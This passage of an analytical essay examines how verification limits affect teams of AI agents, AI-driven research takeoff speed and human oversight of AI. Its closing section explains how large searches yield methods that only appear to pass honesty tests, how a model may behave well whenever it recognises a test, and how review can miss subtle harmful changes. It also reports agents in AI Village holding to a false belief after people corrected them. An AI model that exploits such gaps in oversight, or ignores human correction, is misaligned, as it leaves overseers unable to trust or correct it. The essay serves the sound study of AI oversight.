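Verifier mistakes also do more harm when results are shared, because everyone copies whatever is at the top of the leaderboard. Bianchi and colleagues repeatedly had to repair their scoring programs. In the kissing-number scorer, ordinary computer arithmetic couldn't distinguish a tiny overlap from none, so they raised the precision to 80 digits. The site also doesn't store submissions that don't beat an agent's own best score, so other agents can learn from those attempts only if someone describes them on the forum.

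### Which tasks suit a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of small team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, the agents never communicated, and the system simply joined their outputs. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals. The fourth combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between agents. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent.

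| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (coordinator) | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (debate) | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (debate) | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (no communication) | −19.2% |
| Software issues | 52.2% | −2.1% (coordinator and discussion) | −14.9% |
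| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (coordinator and discussion) | −70.0% |

The best team raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average relative change across all benchmarks and kinds of team was −0.3%.

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news and a third studies the firm's operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide this way. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials into place and crafts the wall. A team with a coordinator had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, although the look-up is instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the messages used up tokens the team needed for thinking.

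Teams also tended not to help when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The command-line and software results are less certain because each model attempted only 20 tasks on those benchmarks.

The poor results for teams that didn't communicate are consistent with the gains from repeated sampling, because these teams had no verifier to pick the best output and each member had only a share of the budget.

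Communication increases quickly as teams grow. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns rises with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents, so doubling a team more than triples its turns. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, while a team with both a coordinator and direct discussion between agents took 44. They tested at most nine agents and kept the budget fixed, so a search with thousands of agents and a much larger budget might behave differently.

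Anthropic tried a larger group on a task that divides easily. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which ones were valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents assigned to particular sections of code found 21 using 6.5 million.

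The agents with a forum found about three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents, but roughly half of those flaws were in code that the independent agents were not told to search. In the code that both groups searched, they found flaws at similar rates per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so running both methods found far more than either alone. The agents with a forum built their own tools and specialized in different kinds of flaws, which probably explains some of the difference.

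Each flaw in that test was a separate discovery, but when Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a game, their work had to fit together. Older models mostly failed at this, proposing hundreds of conflicting changes and then abandoning many of them. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent worked on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files extensively and merged most of its work, though its games, like all the others, were still bad.

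Together, these tests suggest that agents should communicate more when they have different pieces of the answer or can reuse each other's progress. In the long formalization task, for example, teams with shared notes beat independent agents. When a task is short and each step depends on the last, one agent with the whole budget is often better.

### How errors spread

Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members didn't communicate, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more tasks failed. A single agent failed 53% of tasks on average, a team with a coordinator failed 54% and a team that didn't communicate failed 63%. Working without any checks therefore made failure about 1.2 times as likely as it was for a single agent.

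Errors can do more damage when agents keep them in a shared memory for days. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents from several companies work together using email, a group chat and persistent memory. In mid-2025, four agents organizing an event came to believe in a list that didn't exist. They spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real, and one agent tried to rebuild it from old emails. The agents' stored notes kept reinforcing the belief. The four agents were different models, so using different models wasn't enough on its own to prevent the error from spreading.

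Errors can also come from outside sources. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) cites an investigation in which paid services published many articles online about a smart wristband that doesn't exist. Several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice. This tactic easily fools agents that count matching articles as independent confirmation.

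A false result can also spread because it makes work easier. Paglieri and colleagues (2026) simulated a research conference of AI agents, in which an invalid shortcut spread from one agent to others, though some agents objected. An objection can protect the group only if others see it and take it seriously, so a system for sharing results needs to share objections too.

### What copies gain and lose

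*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) lists large groups of AI agents as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Such groups have some clear advantages over human ones. For example, an agent can send another agent its complete notes and code in seconds, while a person who leaves a project takes much of what they know with them.

An agent that receives a file still has to read the notes in it, which uses tokens and takes up space in its limited working memory. Anthropic remarks that for agents, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it. Human teams often hold meetings to agree on a plan because carrying out the wrong one would waste a lot of effort. For agents, trying several plans and comparing the results may take less work than agreeing on one first.

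Agents also don't always share important information, or use it when others share it. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four agents had favored the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents had pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents were right about 85% of the time, but groups of other models only 17% to 36%. The agents could have exchanged every fact within seconds, but when groups chose wrongly, either agents didn't mention the decisive facts or the others stuck with the apparent consensus.

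Being more trusting isn't a general solution. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent chose between options using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. An agent needs to look at the evidence to know when to believe a lone colleague and when to doubt a lone source that contradicts the others.

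Copies of a model are worst at noticing errors they are all prone to. Iyengar found that models share many blind spots, and copies of one model share nearly all of them, so a thousand copies that accept a result may provide little more assurance than one. It is therefore better to check results with something that fails differently, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a person.

### When to check before sharing

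Checking a result before sharing it prevents other searchers from wasting time on an error, but it also delays correct results. Some searchers may duplicate the work in the meantime, as other groups did during Google DeepMind's Erdős project.

Suppose that a result has probability q of being correct and that M searchers would use it. If it is correct, each of them gains g hours of work for every hour they have it sooner. If it is wrong, each wastes w hours before noticing. A check takes T hours, costs c hours of work and never makes a mistake. Checking first is then worthwhile if

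(1 − q) × w > q × g × T + c/M

The left side is the waste the check prevents per searcher, and the right side is what each searcher loses by waiting plus a share of the resources the check uses.

Suppose there are 1,000 searchers and a result that is 90% likely to be correct. If it is correct, it makes each searcher 10% more productive (g = 0.1), and if it is wrong, each wastes 20 hours. Checking the result takes 100 hours of work.

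| Situation | Check first if it takes less than |
|---|---|
| The example above | 21 hours |
| Only 10 searchers | Never worthwhile |
| The result is only 10% likely to be correct | 1,790 hours (75 days) |
| An error wastes 200 hours instead of 20 | 221 hours (9 days) |

A larger audience multiplies the harm from an error and the harm from waiting by the same factor, so audience size alone doesn't favor caution. It does spread the time spent on a check over more searchers. If ten searchers share the result of a 100-hour check, the check takes 10 hours per searcher and saves each only 2. If a thousand share it, the check takes six minutes per searcher, and they also avoid running a thousand separate checks.

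Rechecking a formal proof usually takes minutes or hours, so it is almost always worth doing before the proof is shared. A laboratory test that takes three weeks is worth waiting for only if the result is doubtful or an error would waste a great deal of time. In the original example, each searcher would have to lose about 455 hours to an error before the wait was worthwhile. Errors can waste that much time when searchers build on each other's work, because a mistake in one result may invalidate many later ones. If the searchers are copies with the same blind spots, they may also take longer to notice the mistake.

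Searchers can avoid much of the wait by sharing the result immediately and marking it as unchecked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends labeling the shared files that someone has verified and telling agents to give those more weight. Others can explore what would follow from an unchecked result but wait for the outcome of the check before relying on it. Agents have to keep the label when they copy the result into their own notes, and someone has to update it when the check is finished.

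## What checking limits imply for takeoff speed

AI companies use AI to build better AI, which then helps build the next version. Takeoff speed is how fast capabilities grow once AI does most AI research. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, progress could keep accelerating even without more chips or people, a scenario researchers call a software intelligence explosion. Whether this happens depends partly on how quickly companies can tell real improvements from false ones.

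AI already seems to be speeding up this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 wouldn't surprise METR. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

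### Where checking enters the loop

AI researchers check ideas when they choose which experiments to run, when they run them, and when they judge whether a gain in a small model will hold in a large one.

Suppose a company's AI instances have 1,000 ideas for training models more efficiently, and ten of these would help the company's next large model. Testing an idea on a small model takes one unit of compute. This test passes eight of the ten good ideas, but it also passes 5% of the bad ones, because some gains are luck and others disappear in larger models. About 58 ideas remain. If testing each of these at large scale takes 100 units, the small tests use 1,000 units in total and the large ones use 5,800.

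A more accurate small test would save most of this compute. If it passed only 1% of the bad ideas, 18 ideas would remain, and the total would fall from 6,800 units to 2,800. The company could then find about 2.4 times as many improvements with the same chips.

Researchers with good taste can reject some bad ideas before testing them. If they could discard half of the bad ideas this way and keep all the good ones, the original total would fall to about 3,800 units. They can also test many changes in one large run, but if the result is disappointing, they won't know which change caused it.

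### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, originally a rule about running programs on several processors, shows how much a slow stage can hold back the rest. If checking takes a share c of the time and doesn't speed up, while everything else becomes s times faster, then

total speedup = 1 / (c + (1 − c)/s)

If checking takes 20% of the time, the total speedup can't exceed five, even if everything else becomes instant.

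| Speed of everything else | Total speedup, checking at today's speed | Total speedup, checking twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.7× | 2× |
| 10× | 3.6× | 5.6× |
| 100× | 4.8× | 9.3× |
| Instant | 5× | 10× |

If checking capped the speedup from AI at a factor of five, AI could still bring five years of progress in one year. The cap would also be hard to notice at first. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. That could happen with no cap, or with a cap of five and everything except checking running about 2.1 times as fast. So the present speedup provides little evidence about whether checking will become a limit later.

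In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI can speed up a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

The cap holds only if people keep checking as carefully as before. At the software company that told its engineers to double their output, reviewers approved more changes without comment. Reviewers at an AI company in a hurry could do the same, and the company would move faster until the errors they missed set it back.

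Amdahl's law also assumes that extra work of other kinds can't make up for missing checks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relaxes this assumption. If only people can do a share h of research tasks, and AI has unlimited compute for the others, then

maximum speedup = (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. If σ is zero, this is Amdahl's law, and a human share of 20% caps the speedup at 5x. At the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the same share caps it at about 62x.

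It is unclear whether 0.61 is right for checking. A company can partly make up for slow writing by doing more planning, but producing more untested changes does little to make up for slow testing. The cap from checking may therefore be much closer to 5 than to 62.

### The parallelization penalty

More researchers don't speed up progress in proportion, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists often represent this parallelization penalty with an exponent λ between 0 and 1:

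research output ∝ (research labor)^λ

With an exponent of 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labor has the effect of only about a 32-fold increase, the square root of 1,000. With an exponent of 0.7 the effect is about 126-fold, and with 0.3 it is about eightfold.

The two limits also combine. If a thousandfold increase in AI labor makes everything except checking 32 times faster, and checking still takes 20% of the original total time, the total speedup is about 4.4 times.

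A large penalty for running agents in parallel makes an agent's speed more valuable than the number of agents. Suppose a company can run either 1,000 agents at normal speed or 100 agents at ten times normal speed. With an exponent of 0.5, the 1,000 agents do the work of about 32 agents that never get in each other's way. The 100 fast agents do the work of ten such agents running at ten times normal speed, or 100 at normal speed.

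Nobody knows whether the exponent for AI agents is higher or lower than for people. As a human field grows, it may have to hire less able researchers, while the thousandth copy of a model is as capable as the first. But copies tend to produce the same ideas, and in tests of small agent teams, coordination used up much of the budget.

### When progress feeds on itself

Even if checking limits greatly reduce the gains from adding AI researchers, an intelligence explosion can still occur if their number grows fast enough. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software makes AI twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips. But ideas also become harder to find, so the next doubling in efficiency takes more research.

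The key question, as Tom Davidson puts it, is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Call this number r. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of software takes

2^((1 − r)/r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.8, each takes about 19% more time, and progress slows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Daniel Eth, concludes from empirical evidence that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

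Past values of r may not apply to AI because the people who generated ideas also checked them, so doubling the number of researchers roughly doubled both the number of ideas and the capacity to check them. If AI doubles the number of ideas but not the capacity to check them, r will be lower than it was in the past, but it could be higher if AI improves checking more than generation.

Tadepalli separates two ways AI can improve. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on them per chip. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. The tasks AI can't do limit overall progress if only efficiency improves. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

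Capability and efficiency each have their own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion to occur. Tadepalli estimates r at 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations, and efficiency is usually the weaker of the two.

Because r is proportional to λ in this model, a small difference in the parallelization penalty can change the outcome. If λ were 10% lower for AI agents than in the historical data, the central estimate of r for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.96, and progress would eventually slow. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute that experiments use, so the model can't show whether a compute shortage would prevent an explosion.

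### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a more detailed model that does include experiments. It works roughly as follows:

1. People and AI agents supply coding labor, which they use to write and run experiments.
2. The supply of chips for experiments limits how many they can run. Faster coding helps less and less as more finished experiments wait for chips.
3. Research taste determines how much the company gains from each experiment. In this model, it covers choosing research directions, selecting experiments and interpreting the results.
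4. The number of experiments multiplied by the value of each gives the total research effort, which improves the software. Each further improvement takes more effort.
5. Better software leads to AI with more coding ability and better taste, and the loop starts again.

An important milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI.

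After coding is automated, chips limit the number of experiments, so the fastest takeoffs in the model come mainly from better taste. Taste alone can produce an explosion if it improves faster than ideas become harder to find. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether AI can learn to judge experiments in advance.

AI Futures Project has changed its estimates several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

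*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make coding 20 times as fast. By these estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

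They also changed the model so that the company has to train a new AI before it benefits from some software improvements, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. For example, a company that needs three months to train each AI can train at most four generations a year, no matter how quickly its agents have ideas.

The METR report then surprised the group. In their August forecasts, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. All contributors to the November update now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. When they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, the median date was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

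Lifland and colleagues say their analysis of why the model was wrong is highly preliminary. The new dates also depend more on the METR report than on any other source, and METR considers its own estimate very uncertain.

### A simpler model from METR

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and some are little more than guesses. Thomas Kwa describes an alternative with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026. If L is the amount of human labor, f the share of tasks AI can do and C the amount of compute, then

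research output = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the rest. If AI does 99% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labor. This is Amdahl's law, with the added assumption that the tasks AI does are never the bottleneck.

The exponent α then reduces the benefit. Kwa's assumptions imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so the hundredfold gain in labor raises research output only 1.6 to 5 times. Most of the growth in output comes from more compute. Even so, the median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032, and most simulations have 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035.

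This model helps explain why a 1.7-fold speedup is so large. Even at the highest value of α, raising research output by a factor of 1.7 through labor alone takes about 4.6 times as much labor, which would require AI to do about 78% of the tasks.

Kwa made the model deliberately conservative by assuming that AI never automates every task and by not including research taste as a separate factor. Kwa therefore regards the model as a forecast of when automation will arrive, not of how fast takeoff will be afterwards, and notes that superhuman research taste could make takeoff faster.

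### Which models represent checking

None of these models has a separate quantity for checking.

| Model | What drives progress | Where checking is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures | Coding labor, experiment compute and research taste | In research taste, experiment compute and the wait for training |
| METR | Human labor, automation and compute | In compute and the tasks AI can't yet do |
| Forethought | Software improvements that allow more AI research | In the overall return, r |
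| Tadepalli | Capability and efficiency | In the tasks only people can do |

The AI Futures Model comes closest to accounting for checking limits, because its measure of taste covers both choosing and interpreting experiments, which are forms of checking. But by combining the two, the measure could miss cases where an AI becomes very good at choosing promising experiments while remaining too willing to believe their results.

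*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) represents checking more directly. In its model, research productivity rises some time after capability improves, and only part of the potential gain remains after a new system is evaluated, trained and deployed. A company could therefore automate nearly all of its research and still gain little if most of the output failed evaluation.

Running the loop without people would require a good enough automatic checker. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the general case, no checker that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. This result is related to the fact that no program can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. The limit still holds if the checker is hidden from the AI or uses randomness with a limited error rate.

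Despite this result, the checker can still test every proposal if there are finitely many and it only has to measure their performance on a limited test. AI companies do something like this whenever they run a benchmark. The guarantee covers only the benchmark score, so it is no more useful than the benchmark.

### Trammell's missing quantity

Trammell argues that standard models also leave out the time experiments take. The models include a parallelization penalty, but they still allow arbitrarily fast progress with enough researchers. With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a billion times as many researchers would make a year of progress in about 17 minutes. No laboratory could do that, because most experiments take longer than 17 minutes to finish.

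Trammell's alternative caps the number of researchers a field can use at once. Better tools for dividing and recombining work (parallelization technology) raise the cap, and the effect on takeoff depends on how quickly it rises.

| Parallelization technology improves | After AI automates research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | The usual forecast holds |
| More slowly than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
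| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Growth may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

Suppose a field has 1,000 AI researchers and can use at most 10,000. If the number of researchers doubles every month and this ceiling doubles every three months, the researchers reach the ceiling after five months. From then on, only better parallelization technology makes progress faster.

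One reason for a ceiling on takeoff speed is that some experiments have to run one after another. Extra chips let a company do more training runs at once but don't necessarily make any of them finish sooner. Researchers also need time to coordinate their plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work.

Even with many more chips, AI could not avoid these limits by trying every possible experiment at once. Trammell shows this with a model that has 10 trillion parameters. If each parameter had only two possible values, there would still be 2^(10 trillion) models to try, far too many to store, so someone always has to choose what to test.

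Better checking can itself allow more work to be done in parallel. In Trammell's example of a robot factory, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many improvements side by side. Small experiments that reliably predicted the results of large ones would do the same for AI research.

Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the ceiling a lot at once. Developers might also learn to train agents to think in different ways, which could help because a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If agents could one day exchange memories directly, coordination might almost stop being a problem, and the main limit would then be how many experiments have to be run one after another.

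Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period. They could try to make NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Fixing the period separates the penalty for working in parallel from the tendency of ideas to become harder to find over the years. Researchers would look for the group size at which new agents mostly duplicate work, then test whether better coordination tools raise that size.

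Trammell has also suggested studying the history of improvements to NanoGPT. If most of them work independently of one another, researchers could have found them at the same time. If each depends on earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence.

### Is AI research easy to check?

Some people expect a fast takeoff because AI research has automatic metrics. A computer can measure how well a model predicts text, how long it takes to train and how many test questions it answers correctly. The task of improving NanoGPT has most of Wei's five properties of verifiable tasks, because the target is clear, the test is short, and results can be ranked by time.

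This argument is strong when applied to efficiency improvements. If a change lets a model reach the same performance with half the compute, a computer can measure the saving. Efficiency is also usually the weaker of Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion, so AI may be able to check the kind of progress that matters most.

The argument is weaker for other kinds of progress. An automatic score can quickly measure a gain on a small model, but the company needs to know whether the gain holds on a large model. As the easy gains run out, the remaining ones may also be harder to distinguish from luck.

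Nobody has a good automatic measure of general intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues call the "Evaluation Problem". An AI that improves itself needs a constant supply of new tests, but it may quickly master each one or find a bug in it. Once AI is better than people at a task, people can't provide reference answers for it. Self-improvement could then stall, or raise scores without making the AI more capable.

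Genewein and colleagues suggest two solutions. AI could create new benchmarks as fast as it outgrows old ones, for example by having one system set problems for another. Or developers could judge AI by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though feedback from such goals is slow and irregular.

METR's own assessment shows how much work remains after automatic scoring. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks estimating whether progress at Anthropic had accelerated. One important input was an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

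When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. The benchmark scores don't show which explanation is right. AI research is therefore easy to check when it aims to reach a fixed score with less compute, but much harder to check when it aims to build a more capable system.

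### What might set the pace

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations in August and September 2025. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Many of them thought AI lacked creativity, but two said the bottleneck was validation, because AI could easily produce many ideas but not pick out the good ones.

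One PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognize the valuable ones, and models tend to learn what is typical rather than exceptional. If that is right, a thousand agents would mostly produce more mediocre ideas.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that AI systems improve themselves most where a strong verifier, such as a proof checker, judges the results, and least where a model has to judge itself. Most recent systems therefore use outside signals, such as the result of running a program. But the survey may overstate the importance of verifiers, because researchers prefer to work on problems where they can measure success. AI companies also don't publish much of their most advanced work.

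Chen and colleagues add that better verifiers would solve only part of the problem of choosing research directions. Someone also has to decide what is worth evaluating, since even a perfect test of whether a model is better at chess wouldn't show whether chess was worth working on.

Compute for experiments was a more common concern among the people Field and colleagues interviewed, with 11 of the 25 mentioning it as a possible limit. An AI that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for a training run to finish, and Genewein and colleagues expect experiments to keep getting larger. This is partly a checking problem too, since an experiment is a way to check an idea. But more chips would ease a shortage of experiments, whereas companies that run the wrong experiments or misread the results would benefit from better judgment.

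Better AI might relieve both shortages. A researcher at an AI company told Field and colleagues that an important threshold is whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, which models couldn't do "until relatively recently." The researcher expected human time to stop being a constraint once models passed that threshold. An AI with better taste would also need fewer experiments per discovery, as in the example with 1,000 ideas.

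Recent progress is some evidence for this view. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

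A checking bottleneck that has no visible effect at a twofold speedup could still matter at a tenfold one. Checking also has to improve at least as fast as generation, because better generators can make mistakes that are harder to catch. Epoch AI found that current models prefer their own output to better human work, which suggests that their judgment still lags behind their other abilities.

Finally, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organizational change than on AI's capabilities. For example, a hospital has to train staff and change its procedures before it benefits from a better diagnostic system. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance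 on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones.

Slow institutions are a good reason to expect a delay between a new capability and its effects on society, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress inside an AI company, which can give its own researchers a new model long before a hospital buys one. Governments could also slow that progress by requiring evaluations before a company trains or releases a more powerful model. Genewein and colleagues consider this plausible, especially after a serious accident, but think competition between countries and companies would work against it.

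On present evidence, checking seems more likely to slow a takeoff than to stop one. Much of AI research has usable metrics, and even a strict fivefold cap would allow very fast progress. The case for a long delay is stronger if further progress depends on new research directions, because AI would then need good judgment about ideas that no existing benchmark can measure.

### Measurements that would help

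Asking researchers how much AI helps them isn't enough. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers said AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) had also criticized an Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and the questions weren't detailed enough.

Controlled trials have become harder to run too. METR (2026) said in February that many developers refused to join its latest trial because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. Recording how long a task takes is also difficult when a developer has several agents working at once.

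An extended version of Trammell's experiment could separate some of the possible limits. Researchers would have to keep the agents the same and change one other thing at a time. Adding agents wouldn't show which limit was responsible, because a shortage of good judgment, compute or coordination could make the extra agents useless.

| Change | If judgment is the limit | If experiment compute is the limit | If coordination is the limit |
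|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much compute for experiments | Small gain | Large gain | Small gain |
| A judge that knows which gains will hold in larger models | Large gain | Some gain, because fewer experiments go to waste | Small gain |
| Better tools for dividing and combining work | Small gain | Small gain | Large gain |

To create such a judge, researchers could test a set of changes on larger models in advance and hide the results from the agents. They should also include a problem where the measure of success is less obvious, such as finding training data that makes a model better at research in general. NanoGPT alone would probably make checking look too easy, because much of the checking is timing the run.

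Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models would show whether their ability to judge ideas improves as fast as their ability to produce them. Before each round, the models could predict which experiments would succeed, and researchers could compare those predictions with human experts' predictions. If the models' judgment improved much more slowly, forecasts that rely on rapidly improving taste would be too optimistic.

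AI companies could also record what share of their improvements on small models also work on large ones, and what share of each project's time is spent waiting for experiments or reviews. The share of time spent waiting is the c in Amdahl's law. If it rises as AI speeds up the other work, the company is getting closer to the maximum speedup the law allows.

Tadepalli considers efficiency the most valuable thing to measure for determining whether an explosion is possible at all. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten. No explosion occurs in the fifth of the simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth end in one.

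## What checking limits imply for human oversight

People who oversee AI systems, like researchers who check candidates, face more output than they can read. But mistakes in oversight can do more harm. A false result in research usually wastes time until someone tries to build on it and finds the error. In the 19th century, for example, most physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea only after experiments and then relativity contradicted it.

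Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that AI safety can't rely on this kind of correction. If overseers wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe, a company may deploy it, and it may do serious harm before anyone discovers the mistake.

### How the review load grows

Suppose a company's AI agents make 100,000 changes a day to its software and training runs. If 0.1% of the changes are harmful and review catches 95% of those, about 5 slip through daily. If the agents make ten times as many changes and review still catches 95% of the harmful ones, about 50 slip through.

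| Situation | Changes per day | Harmful changes | Share caught | Slip through per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Ten times the output | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 95% | 50 |
| Ten times the output, better review | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 5 |
| Ten times the output, agents cause harm a tenth as often | 1,000,000 | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Ten times the output, reviewers read only one change in ten | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 905 |

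At this scale, a disaster can become likely within a year even if only one missed change in 10,000 leads to one. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 17% with 5 missed changes a day and 84% with 50.

Higher output also tends to make review worse. With 2,000 reviewers working eight hours a day, each change gets about ten minutes at the original output and one minute at ten times the output. If review flags 1% of harmless changes, the number of false alarms that someone has to investigate also rises, from about 1,000 a day to 10,000.

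Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, warns that false alarms make people complacent, and that people who watch a competent automated process tend to stop double-checking after the first few rounds. Lermen also estimates that 10,000 AI researchers, each producing 1,000 tokens a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would get through about 100 million words, or roughly one ten-thousandth as much. If computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, the share people could read would fall to about a millionth in four years.

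Nobody needs to read every failed attempt, which makes oversight somewhat easier. For a proof checked in Lean, people only need to read the statement. For most other work, they would need a summary, which an AI system would have to write. They would have to trust that system not to leave out anything important.

### Why large searches strain an overseer

Suppose a company wants a training method that makes a model honest. None of the methods its agents propose works, but each has a 1% chance of passing the company's honesty test. If the agents try ten methods, there is about a 10% chance that at least one passes. If they try 1,000, the company ends up with about ten methods that appear to work but don't.

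Agents can find a test's mistakes without intending to deceive anyone. Trying many methods and keeping whatever passes is enough, just as best-of-n sampling can pick an answer that the verifier scores too highly.

A second test helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. If each test passes 1% of bad methods, the chance that at least one of 1,000 bad methods passes both is about 10%. But the second test adds little if bad methods pass both tests for the same reason, for instance because the model has learned to behave well whenever it recognizes a test.

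Training can strain reviewers in a similar way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that when people's approval is the training signal, AI learns to avoid the errors people notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones they miss. In the example above, suppose 95 of the 100 harmful changes are obvious, 5 are subtle, and reviewers catch only the obvious ones. Training that removes 90 of the obvious ones makes the agents look ten times safer, but 5 harmful changes still get past review every day, or 50 at ten times the output.

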